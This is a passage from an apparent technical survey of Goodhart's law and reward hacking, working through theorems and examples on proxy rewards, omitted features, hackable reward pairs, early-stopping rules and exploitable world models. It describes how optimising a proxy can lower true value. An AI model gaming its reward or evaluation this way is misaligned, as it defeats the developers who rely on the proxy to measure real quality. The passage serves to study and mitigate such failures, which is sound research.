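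Utility falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. With ε = 1, about one candidate in 180 billion passes a threshold of 1,000, and the average U of those that do is about −2.4. To bring the most common utility down to −5, the threshold would have to be about 4 × 10¹⁵. Gans's three outputs, for which U is bounded below, do more harm in a best-of-100 search than this construction does in any feasible search. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based on the mean and variance of the error, but it doesn't describe a practical danger.

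### A simulated recommender

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case where the dependence comes from a mistaken assumption about users. A recommender sends a user one item, a number, in each of 100 rounds. The user's underlying preference is 0.2, but their current preference is a weighted average of that number and the items they have already seen. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by ω divided by the round number. The candidate recommenders differ only in ω.

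Both M and U add up the user's satisfaction over all rounds, but they differ in how easily the user's preference shifts. The underlying preference carries as much weight as 50 items in M and five in U, so the recommendations change what the user wants much more quickly than M assumes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω, and M and U had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest U had an ω of 0.31 and a U of 56,539. The candidate with the highest M had an ω of 0.19 and an M of 61,099, but its U was 986, less than 2% of the highest U. The differences between M and U appeared to have a heavy-tailed distribution.

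The size of this failure depends heavily on the satisfaction formula, 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is an item's distance from the current preference. An item at a distance of 0.003 adds about 52,600 to the total, and one at 0.1 adds about 100. A single near-perfect match can therefore supply almost all of the best score, and a small change in the user's preferences can remove that contribution. A smoother formula would probably have produced a smaller gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

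They argue more generally that tests on fixed data miss how an algorithm affects its own future data. M is the algorithm's performance on historical records, and U is its performance on what users do after it is deployed. They speculate that U may have a heavy negative tail that M lacks, because some algorithms do great damage once deployed. The error M − U would then be enormous for the most harmful algorithms.

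An error of this kind makes selection dangerous when the property that causes the damage also raises the test score, as when a recommender gets more clicks by making its users addicted. If the harmful algorithms test no better than the others, they pass at the same rate and selection leaves their share unchanged, even if the error is enormous.

### Features that stop tracking quality

Reward models can acquire dependent errors in a similar way. A reward model may rely on a feature that correlates with quality in its training comparisons but not elsewhere. Gans's spurious score represents such a feature. If the feature's relation to quality changes between the preference data and actual use, optimisation can favour outputs with a lot of the feature and little quality.

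Suppose, for example, that an answer's quality depends only on its length, with U = 2L − 0.2L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 500 words, as the answer covers more of the question, and then falls as more padding is added. Suppose the raters saw only answers of up to 300 words, with lengths spread evenly over that range. The best straight-line fit to their judgements is M = 0.3 + 1.4L, which has a correlation of 0.99 with U over those answers.

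| Length in words | M | U |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| 1,200 | 17.1 | −4.8 |

If the chatbot only writes answers of up to 300 words, best-of-n is safe at any n, because the longest answer is also the best. Reinforcement learning can teach the chatbot to write longer answers. Past 500 words, every extra word increases the error and lowers U, while M keeps rising.

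Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error in real reward models depends on U, and think that optimising for high error may activate features in the reward model that are bad for U. They suggest it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that a response with a large error would be no worse than any other, but they leave open how to do it.

Why a feature is related to quality also matters. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns from data without accounting for its causal structure ends up with a proxy that is misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, in which a hidden factor affects several variables; a new structure they call "mirror confounding"; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

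Confounding can make a proxy fail even when its error is normal and independent of U. Suppose long answers are better only because careful writers produce both length and quality. Let U equal the writer's care, and let M, the length, equal care plus independent noise, with both care and noise standard normal. This is the independent normal case with ε = 1, so choosing an existing answer whose M is 4 gives an expected U of 2. But if training adds 4 units of length to every answer without adding care, M rises by 4 and U does not change. The two cases start from the same base distribution and differ only in how the optimiser raises M, so no statistic computed from that distribution can distinguish them.

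## Proxies that leave out part of what matters

A proxy can fail even if it has no random error. Suppose U depends on several features of the world, M includes only some of them, and the features all compete for the same limited resources. An optimiser can then raise M by taking resources from the features that M leaves out. For example, if U = x + y and M = x, the error ξ is −y, so every cut to y makes the error larger.

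### The omitted-feature theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by n numbers, one for each feature that U depends on. U rises with every feature. M depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. Every feature has a lower bound, and the resources a state uses must stay within a fixed limit. Raising any feature uses more resources, so once the limit is reached, raising one feature means lowering another. The optimiser moves the world through the states that meet these constraints until M reaches its maximum.

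If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose one were still above its lower bound. Lowering it slightly would leave M unchanged but free part of the budget. Using that part to increase any feature that M includes would raise M, so M could not have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. M includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so U is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, U rises to 20, when all four features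 are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0.

The squares keep U from falling without limit, although the paper presents this as a case where sufficiently low lower bounds would let it. A diversity of −7 uses as many resources as a diversity of 7, so resource use is lowest at 0 and the optimiser has no reason to go below it. U ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are. An omitted feature goes to the level that uses the fewest resources, which is its lowest level only if resource use always rises with the feature. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), published its reviews of the paper, in which one reviewer complained that these assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work".

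The theorem holds for any U, so it also covers proxies that measure something U does not depend on. Suppose students have between 0 and 10 hours to study, and spend 40% to 60% of that time on understanding the subject (U) and the rest on test technique (M). Both the hours and the shares are uniformly distributed. The correlation between M and U is 0.90, because students with more time do more of both. Selecting the student with the highest M works well, since that student has spent about 4 hours on understanding, compared with an average of 2.5. But if a student with 10 hours sets out to maximise M, they will spend all 10 on technique, and U will fall to 0.

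### Happiness and beauty

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a case with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). U is x + y, M is x, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best affordable state has both features at 3.32, which gives a U of 6.64. Maximising M instead drives y to 0 and x to log₂ 19, or 4.25, so U is also 4.25. The table follows an optimiser that starts at (3, 3), spends the spare budget first and gives up beauty only when it has to:

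| Happiness (x = M) | Beauty (y) | U |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Once the budget is used up, giving up a small amount of beauty adds 2ʸ/2ˣ times as much happiness, which is a good trade only while y is larger than x. Near the end, each unit of beauty given up adds only about a nineteenth of a unit of happiness, but the optimiser continues because M still rises.

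If the same optimiser starts from (2, 2), it ends in the same place, but U rises slightly overall, from 4 to 4.25. U reaches 6 on the way, then loses most of that gain as the optimiser continues to increase M.

### When the omission does harm

Pushing the omitted features to their lower bounds can even maximize U. In another of Neth's examples, U = x + 2y, M = y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. A unit of y always adds twice as much to U as a unit of x, so the state with the highest M also has the highest U.

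To exclude such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume what Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level u, the set of affordable states with a U of at least u is closed and bounded when the lower bounds on features are ignored. This means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is unaffordable or has a U below u. They prove that Compactness holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level u, U ends at or below u if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, the optimiser would give up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and U would end at −5.7.

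Neth has two objections. Compactness does not establish that maximising M does any harm, because the actual lower bounds may not be low enough. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, and yet the world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because beauty cannot fall below 0. (A lower bound of −0.3 would have been enough to reverse this.)

Compactness is also too demanding, because it rules out every U that is bounded below. If U can never fall below some level, the set of feasible states above that level includes all feasible states, and these extend downwards forever. For example, if we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1, maximising M leads to the same bad corner as before, but Compactness fails. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, which is an independent reason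 to reject them.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state that maximises U, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its lower bound in the starting state, and every affordable state that puts this feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state.

Minimal Balance and the theorem together imply a plateau, meaning that maximising M does not maximise U. Actual Balance implies harm, measured against the starting state instead of the average of a base distribution. Actual Balance entails Minimal Balance, but not the reverse. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds from any starting state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where U is 6, but fails at (2, 2), where U is below the 4.25 that is possible without any beauty.

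| Condition | What follows from maximising M | What the condition assumes about U |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | U ends as low as one likes, if a lower bound is low enough | A numerical scale, up to the choice of zero and unit |
| Minimal Balance | U ends below its maximum | Only which states are best |
| Actual Balance | U ends below its starting value | Only which of two states is better |

Someone who doubts that value can be measured on a numerical scale can still accept the two new conditions, because they assume so little. For the same reason, the conditions don't show how large the loss is. On the rescaled utility, moving from (3, 3) to the corner lowers U from 0.998 to 0.986, which satisfies Actual Balance just as well as the original drop from 6 to 4.25.

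To measure the loss, Neth again uses a numerical scale for utility. The ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible U minus the U that results from maximising M. In the example, it is 2.40. Finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if the effort required reduces utility by less than this. The actual proxy loss is the U of the starting state minus the U that results from maximising M. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

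Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports. The theorem puts the omitted features at their lower bounds, and Actual Balance adds that such states are worse than the present one. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a given proxy omits a feature important enough to make this true. Neth's example is a department that maximises its number of publications. If the significance of each paper fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. That is plausible for significance, but much less so for, say, typography. The optimiser must also be able to push the feature to its lower bound, and Neth acknowledges that forces outside its control might prevent this.

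### What happens before the limit

Neth's conditions concern only the long run. They don't determine how soon U starts to fall, because the theorem places almost no restrictions on the optimiser's path. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case U falls immediately, because an optimiser might greatly reduce a feature that M omits in exchange for a tiny gain in M.

A more encouraging result holds if the optimiser does not waste resources. Define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. If M covers the features with the highest sensitivities, and U and the cost are smooth with no increasing returns, then any rise in M near the starting state also raises U. At (2, 3), for example, a unit of budget adds twice as much utility when spent on happiness as on beauty, so counting only happiness is safe at first. The theorem does not specify how far this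 safe region extends.

The effect of optimizing a proxy also depends on the starting state. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners judge it by the number of nails it makes. If the mould is chosen at random, the nails are as likely to be too big as too small, so making more, smaller nails may well improve their size. Real factories have usually already made all the improvements that have no downside, because nobody objects to those. After that, more nails must mean smaller or weaker ones. Even this may not do harm at first, because a factory with a perfectionist culture may be making too few nails.

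A discussion below the post suggests a geometric version, in which U = x + y, M = x, and x² + y² cannot exceed 1. If candidates are spread evenly over this disc, M and U have a correlation of 0.71, and stricter selection on M steadily raises the average U from 0 towards 1. But if a factory starts at the best point, where x and y are both 0.71, maximising M lowers its U from 1.41 to 1. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether U rises or falls depends only on the starting point.

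Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two changes to the optimisation. The first is for the optimiser to hold every omitted feature constant. Any gain in M is then a gain in U, provided that M assigns the correct value to the features it includes. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that this is often undesirable. For example, if M leaves out the height of a growing tree, the optimiser has to keep cutting the tree back. The second is for people to keep redefining M. If M always consists of the most and the least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds the rest constant, U converges to its maximum. The reviewer and Neth both point out that people would need to know U to find those features, and would then have no need for a proxy.

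### Features that get too little

An optimiser may give weight to an omitted feature for reasons other than M. For example, a chatbot may have learned to be accurate before anyone optimised it for ratings. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this by adapting a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees neglect tasks that are hard to measure. In the model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among features, with diminishing returns to each. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far M, rather than U, drives the agent's behaviour, so omitted features get only 1 − λ times their weight in U.

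Suppose there are two equally important features, M counts one of them at its proper weight, and each feature's level is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent divides its effort as follows:

| λ | Effort on the omitted feature | U, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |
| 1 | 0% | 71% |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the case in the last row. An agent only half driven by M loses far less. Wang and Huang add that optimizing M does less harm to omitted features that improve along with the measured ones, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

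They also argue that the distortion grows steadily as AI agents gain tools. Any two tools can interact, so the number of relevant features grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets grow more slowly, so the share of features that M covers shrinks towards zero. But it doesn't follow from their model that the distortion must grow. With λ = 0.9 and one measured feature, U is 77% of the best possible with two features in total, 58% with 10, 77% with 100 and 96% with 1,000. When M omits very many features, the agent spreads most of its effort over them in the right proportions, and the feature that M favours takes only a small share.

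Their treatment of overall scores has a similar problem. They count a reward model that outputs a single number as covering only one feature, but U is also a single number, and it depends on every feature. How many features affect a score matters more than how many numbers the evaluator reports.

A score that covers every feature can still weight them wrongly, which the omitted-feature theorem does not address. In the happiness example, wrong weights do much less damage than leaving a feature out. If M = 3x + y, maximising it gives x = 3.91 and y = 2.32, so U is 6.23, close to the maximum of 6.64. The weight on happiness would have to be four times its correct value before U fell to 6, and nineteen times before beauty reached 0. These results assume that M is a weighted sum. Cross and colleagues allow other forms and find a condition under which some proxy is catastrophic even though it depends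 on every feature.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

A proxy may also be incomplete because it contains too little information about U, even if nobody can name a feature it omits. Marklund and colleagues work out how much information a proxy needs. In their model, the environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. U and M each assign a value to every outcome, with U between −1 and 1. An agent knows the environment perfectly, learns about U only through M, and chooses the policy with the highest expected M.

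The result is called catastrophic if the average U falls below a threshold V. V lies between the average U of the best uninformed policy and the lower average U that results from maximising a reward unrelated to U.

The bound also depends on how attainable the outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that might turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the information that M carries about U must be at least

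(1/p) · KL(V ‖ V₀)

Here V₀ is the average U from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The second factor is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability V₀.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe (U = 1), otherwise has U = 0, and is attainable with probability p. The agent goes down M's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can attain, which takes about 1/p steps on average. The designer cannot predict where the agent will stop, so M must favour safe outcomes down to about that depth. Raising the chance that an outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes 2.3 bits of information. Because the outcomes are independent, the total is 2.3/p bits.

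If p is one in a million, M needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two given responses supplies at most one bit about U, so the designer would have to collect at least 2.3 million such choices. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion. Reaching the minimum does not guarantee safety, because the information might concern outcomes that the agent never considers.

### Which assumptions carry the bound

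Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to a coding agent that runs an energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, so the total would be prohibitive. This estimate seems to confuse the information needed to single out one exact future, which may be terabytes, with the information needed to find any safe one, which is what the bound depends on. Even if V₀ were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the second factor in the formula would be only about 165 bits for a threshold of 0.5. The case for a prohibitive total therefore depends mainly on p being extremely small.

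The value of p depends on how far the designer's information generalises. The basic theorem assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about whether one on Tuesday would be. A second version lets information generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and replaces p with the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

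If they are right, grouping leaves p unchanged. But suppose a group contains ten million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. Then the agent can almost certainly attain at least one of them, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1. Real groups presumably lie between these two cases, and the bound could be enormous or trivial depending on where.

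Because p refers to the most attainable group, one easily attainable group is enough to weaken the bound. If the agent can always leave the grid as it is, and the designer can describe that group of outcomes, then p is close to 1 and the theorem no longer rules out a safe proxy that takes only a few bits to specify. Such a proxy might rank inaction first, which would be safe but not make the agent useful.

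The theorem also assumes that U is independent of which outcomes are attainable. This assumption is doubtful for a grid that already works, since outcomes close to the present state are probably both easier to attain and better than most. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes M before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent could do better if it kept asking the designer about outcomes it was unsure of, but leave the question of when this holds to future work.

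### The same proxy under limited pressure

To prove Goldilocks' Law, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy that helps under slight pressure but can be disastrous when an agent maximises it fully:

M = ηU + noise

The noise is normal and independent of U, and η is a small positive number. Making η smaller reduces the information that M carries about U, to as few bits as one likes. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and multiplies the probability of each by the exponential of λ times its expected M. (This λ is the 1/β of the reweighting rule, applied to policies.)

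When λ is zero, the agent has the same U as an uninformed policy. As λ increases from zero, the average U initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance of U across the policies in the mixture. This rate is positive as long as some of these policies sometimes do better than others, so a small enough amount of pressure helps. If the information bound also applies and the mixture contains every policy, the same proxy leads to catastrophe when λ is large enough.

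The proof limits how far the agent departs from its starting mixture. Marklund and colleagues describe this as limiting the agent's capabilities, though the agent still knows its environment perfectly. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny. If U has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the policies and η is 0.1, the average U initially rises by only 0.001 per unit of λ.

The constructed proxy is also a favourable case, because its noise is independent of U. If a reward model overrated bad policies enough to make M and U negatively correlated across the starting mixture, even the slightest pressure would lower U.

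## Reinforcement-learning policies: when two rewards must disagree

Reinforcement learning optimises a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy's visit frequencies are the average number of times it takes each action in each state, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (the discount factor γ is below 1).

If each action in each state earns a fixed reward, a policy's expected total is the sum of these rewards, each multiplied by its visit frequency, which is how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state. M is this total under the proxy reward, and U is the total under the true reward. Both are linear in the visit frequencies, which makes it very hard for M and U to rank every pair of policies the same way.

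### Hackable and unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call M and U hackable if some change of policy raises M and lowers U, and unhackable otherwise. A change that raises M but leaves U unchanged does not make them hackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If M counts only the attic and the bedroom, M and U are unhackable. Any change that raises M adds at least 1 to U through those two rooms and loses at most 1 through the kitchen, so U never falls. If M counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises M from 0 to 1 and lowers U from 2 to 1.

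The first proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, half the time, raises M from 0 to 0.5 and lowers U from 1 to 0.5, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, M and U can be unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.

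The proof treats each policy's visit frequencies as a point in space. All points with the same M as a given policy lie on a flat surface, and so do all points with the same U. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at that policy, and between them is a wedge of points with a higher M and a lower U. A policy that takes every action with some probability is surrounded by achievable points, so some of them fall in the wedge. Ruling out such points requires the surfaces to coincide and M and U to rise in the same direction. Because both are linear, they then rank every pair of policies the same way.

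The two rewards can still look different, because doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank. Neither does adding a bonus for entering a state, if leaving that state carries a penalty that is equal after discounting.

Restricting the policies usually doesn't help, because the theorem applies to any set that contains all small variations on some policy. Skalse and colleagues show that the nearly optimal policies form such a set, as do the nearly deterministic ones. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post about the paper, adds the policies close to a given base policy. Keeping the trained policy close to its starting point may limit the damage, but it does not make a proxy unhackable.

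The result is different for finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any U, some nontrivial proxy is unhackable on a finite set without ranking the policies exactly as U does. They prove this by gradually rotating the reward from U to −U. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, and at the first tie the rotated reward still contradicts none of U's rankings.

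*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only increase, decrease or stay flat, so the rotation must pass through a trivial reward.

These extra proxies may differ very little from U. Skalse and colleagues work through an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these policies. If U gives any of these 12, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to U can tie just one pair of policies and must rank the rest as U does. The blog post concludes that the exception for finite sets is unlikely to help much in practice.

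### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists between some policies, but not that an optimiser will take it or that U would fall far if it did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the definition as covering cases where optimising the proxy lowers U, which is a much stronger condition than the existence of two policies that M and U rank differently.

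An optimiser may never find some of those policies. The definition treats M and U symmetrically, so a policy with a low M and a very high U is enough to make a pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it is unlikely to ever face a choice between that and cleaner dishes. They also conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", but the second claim does not follow from the first, because hackability is, in their own words, "far from a guarantee of hacking".

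*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises a repaired proxy. It proves that, under its assumptions, the second policy's U is at least as high as the first's, so the repaired proxy is unhackable on that pair. This guarantee is far weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it covers the comparison that matters most to a developer. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also compares the optimised policy with a base policy.

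### Why U falls at a boundary

Whether U falls depends on the route the optimiser takes. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the geometry of visit frequencies. The achievable visit frequencies form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Each reward is a direction, and a policy gets more total reward the further its point lies in that direction. The angle between M and U, measured within the polytope, is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem, any other angle makes the pair hackable, unless one of the rewards is trivial.

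Suppose the polytope is a polygon with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and let M = x and U = x + 2y. An optimiser that starts at (0, 1) and always moves in the direction that raises M fastest passes through these points:

| Point | M | U |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

At first the policy moves straight in the direction of M, and U rises too. At (2, 1) it reaches the sloping edge, where it can raise M only by moving down the edge. Each unit increase in x then lowers y by one unit, which raises M by 1 and lowers U by 1.

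As with the nail factory, the starting point matters. When the starting height is y, U peaks at 3 + y on the sloping edge and then falls to 3.

Here M omits y, which ends at its lower bound, as the omitted-feature theorem predicts. The geometry also applies to proxies that include every feature. For example, M = x + 0.5y includes both features and still leads to (3, 0).

With M = x + 1.1y, the optimiser stops at (2, 1), the best point for U. This proxy is hackable, since switching from (0, 1) to (1.2, 0) raises M from 1.1 to 1.2 and lowers U from 2 to 1.2. But the path of fastest ascent never includes such a switch, and U rises along the whole path from any starting point.

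Moving along the sloping edge lowers U only if the angle between M and U is large enough. If M = x and U = x + wy, the angle must be more than 45 degrees, which means w must be above 1. With w = 0.5, U still rises, from 0.5 to 2.5 to 3.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain why more pressure is riskier. They prove that along the path of fastest ascent, the gain in M per unit of distance never increases. In the polygon, it drops from 1 on the top edge to 0.71 on the sloping edge. Each turn takes the path further from the direction that raises M fastest, which leaves more room for the path to lower U. Real training algorithms don't follow this path exactly, but Karwowski and colleagues expect most to come close.

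### How often U fell in experiments

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each, they drew two rewards at random. They used the first as U and blends of the two as proxies, which ranged from close to U to almost unrelated to it. They increased the optimisation pressure in two ways, by shrinking a bonus for random behaviour and by making the agent's choices more sensitive to differences in value.

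U fell from its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Every pair of rewards was hackable, except any in which M ranked policies as U did or one of the rewards was trivial, so optimising a hackable proxy usually did not make U fall. The phrase "high probability" in the paper's introduction overstates a rate of about one in five.

The rate also depends on how the researchers made the proxies. They blended in random numbers, which developers don't do when they design rewards. In an earlier study cited by Skalse and colleagues, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxies by hand for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

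In a further set of random environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that when the angle between the rewards was larger, U tended to fall further (a correlation of 0.29) and peak earlier (−0.34). The angle explained only about 8% of the variation in how far U fell. This fits the geometry, because the same angle can be harmless or harmful depending on which boundary the path meets.

Other properties of the environment mattered less. Falls were slightly larger when agents gave more weight to the future (correlation 0.07) and slightly smaller when agents had more actions available (correlation −0.06), though Karwowski and colleagues call the influence of the number of actions surprisingly significant. The number of states had no statistically significant effect.

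### Stopping before U can fall

A developer who knew the angle between M and U could stop before the path turned against U. Suppose the angle is at most θ, and the next step makes an angle φ with M. In the worst case U lies on the far side of M, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step can lower U only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. M's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of its reward vector. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is therefore to stop as soon as

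(gain in M) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of M's reward vector)

The inequality in the paper's pseudocode is the wrong way round.

In the polygon, with M = x and U = x + 2y, θ is 63.4 degrees and sin θ is 0.89. On the top edge, M gains 1 per unit of distance, which is more than 0.89, so the optimiser continues. On the sloping edge, M would gain only 0.71, which is less than 0.89, so the optimiser stops at (2, 1), where U is highest.

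If the angle between M and U really is at most θ, no step that the rule allows can lower U. In the experiments, U never fell when Karwowski and colleagues applied it. But they also found that it gave up much of the true reward that maximising M fully would have earned. The losses when they raised the pressure by shrinking the bonus for random behaviour were:

| Environment | Average loss of U | Median loss of U |
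|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

Ignoring the rule gave a higher U on average in every type of environment, even counting the runs in which stopping early helped. Among the runs in which U would otherwise have fallen, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early helped only when the fall would have exceeded about 21% of U's range.

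The rule sacrifices a lot of true reward because the angle alone does not determine on which side of M the true reward lies. In the polygon, U = x − 2y is also 63.4 degrees from M. The rule again stops at (2, 1), where this U is 0, but continuing to (3, 0) would raise it to 3. In higher dimensions, the true reward can lie in many more directions from M, and Karwowski and colleagues note that most of the possible true rewards would still be rising just past the stopping point.

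They describe the stopping point as the one with the highest worst-case U on the path. In the polygon, it has the highest worst-case gain in U, but not the highest worst-case U. If U may be either x + 2y or x − 2y, stopping at (2, 1) guarantees a gain of 2 since the start, while continuing to (3, 0) guarantees only 1. But U itself is either 4 or 0 at (2, 1), and 3 in both cases at (3, 0). A developer who mainly wants to avoid a very low U should continue.

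The rule also requires a reliable θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, U may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of U or from the amount of data behind a learned reward. Visit frequencies are also hard to compute in large environments, where estimates from sample runs may be noisy and take a lot of computation.

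A less wasteful use of the rule is to collect more information about U whenever the rule would otherwise halt training. A better proxy has a smaller angle θ to U, so the optimiser can go further before the next check. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for U if θ shrinks towards zero over successive proxies.

One can also search all policies, not only those on one path, for the one with the highest worst-case true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective for this search, equal to M minus a penalty that grows with θ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also trains a policy against the worst-case true reward, and trains a classifier to estimate the ratios of visit frequencies that the calculation needs.

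### When the model of the environment is wrong

M and U can also disagree when the reward is correct. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of their actions. M is then the total reward a policy would earn if the predictions were right, and U is the total reward it actually earns. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the counterpart of Skalse and colleagues' theorem for this case. Over all stochastic policies, some change of policy raises M and lowers U, unless M and U rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial.

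A policy has different visit frequencies in the model and in reality, so the earlier proof does not apply. The new proof compares how M and U respond to small changes in the policy's action probabilities. If the directions of fastest increase differ at any policy where both can increase, some small change raises M and lowers U. If they match everywhere, M and U rank all policies the same way. The same argument also proves Skalse and colleagues' theorem when applied to two rewards in one environment. The exception for finite sets does not extend to world models, because the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee a safe world model.

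Because exact agreement is so demanding, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. In this version, M and U disagree only if M is more than ε higher for one policy and U is more than ε higher for the other. Skalse and colleagues had suggested a similar relaxation for rewards. If the error ξ = M − U is at most ε in absolute value for every policy, no such disagreement can occur, because ξ would have to differ by more than 2ε between the two policies.

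For world models, the tolerance leads to a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the total probability that it puts in the wrong place. No disagreement larger than ε is possible if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the horizon H is 11 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends H only to about 33 steps, because for small δ the horizon grows with the square root of accuracy. The bound is tight, so δ alone cannot guarantee a longer horizon.

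## Reward-model scores under rising pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as U and measured how its score changed as pressure rose. Later studies have used the same design.

### The founding experiment

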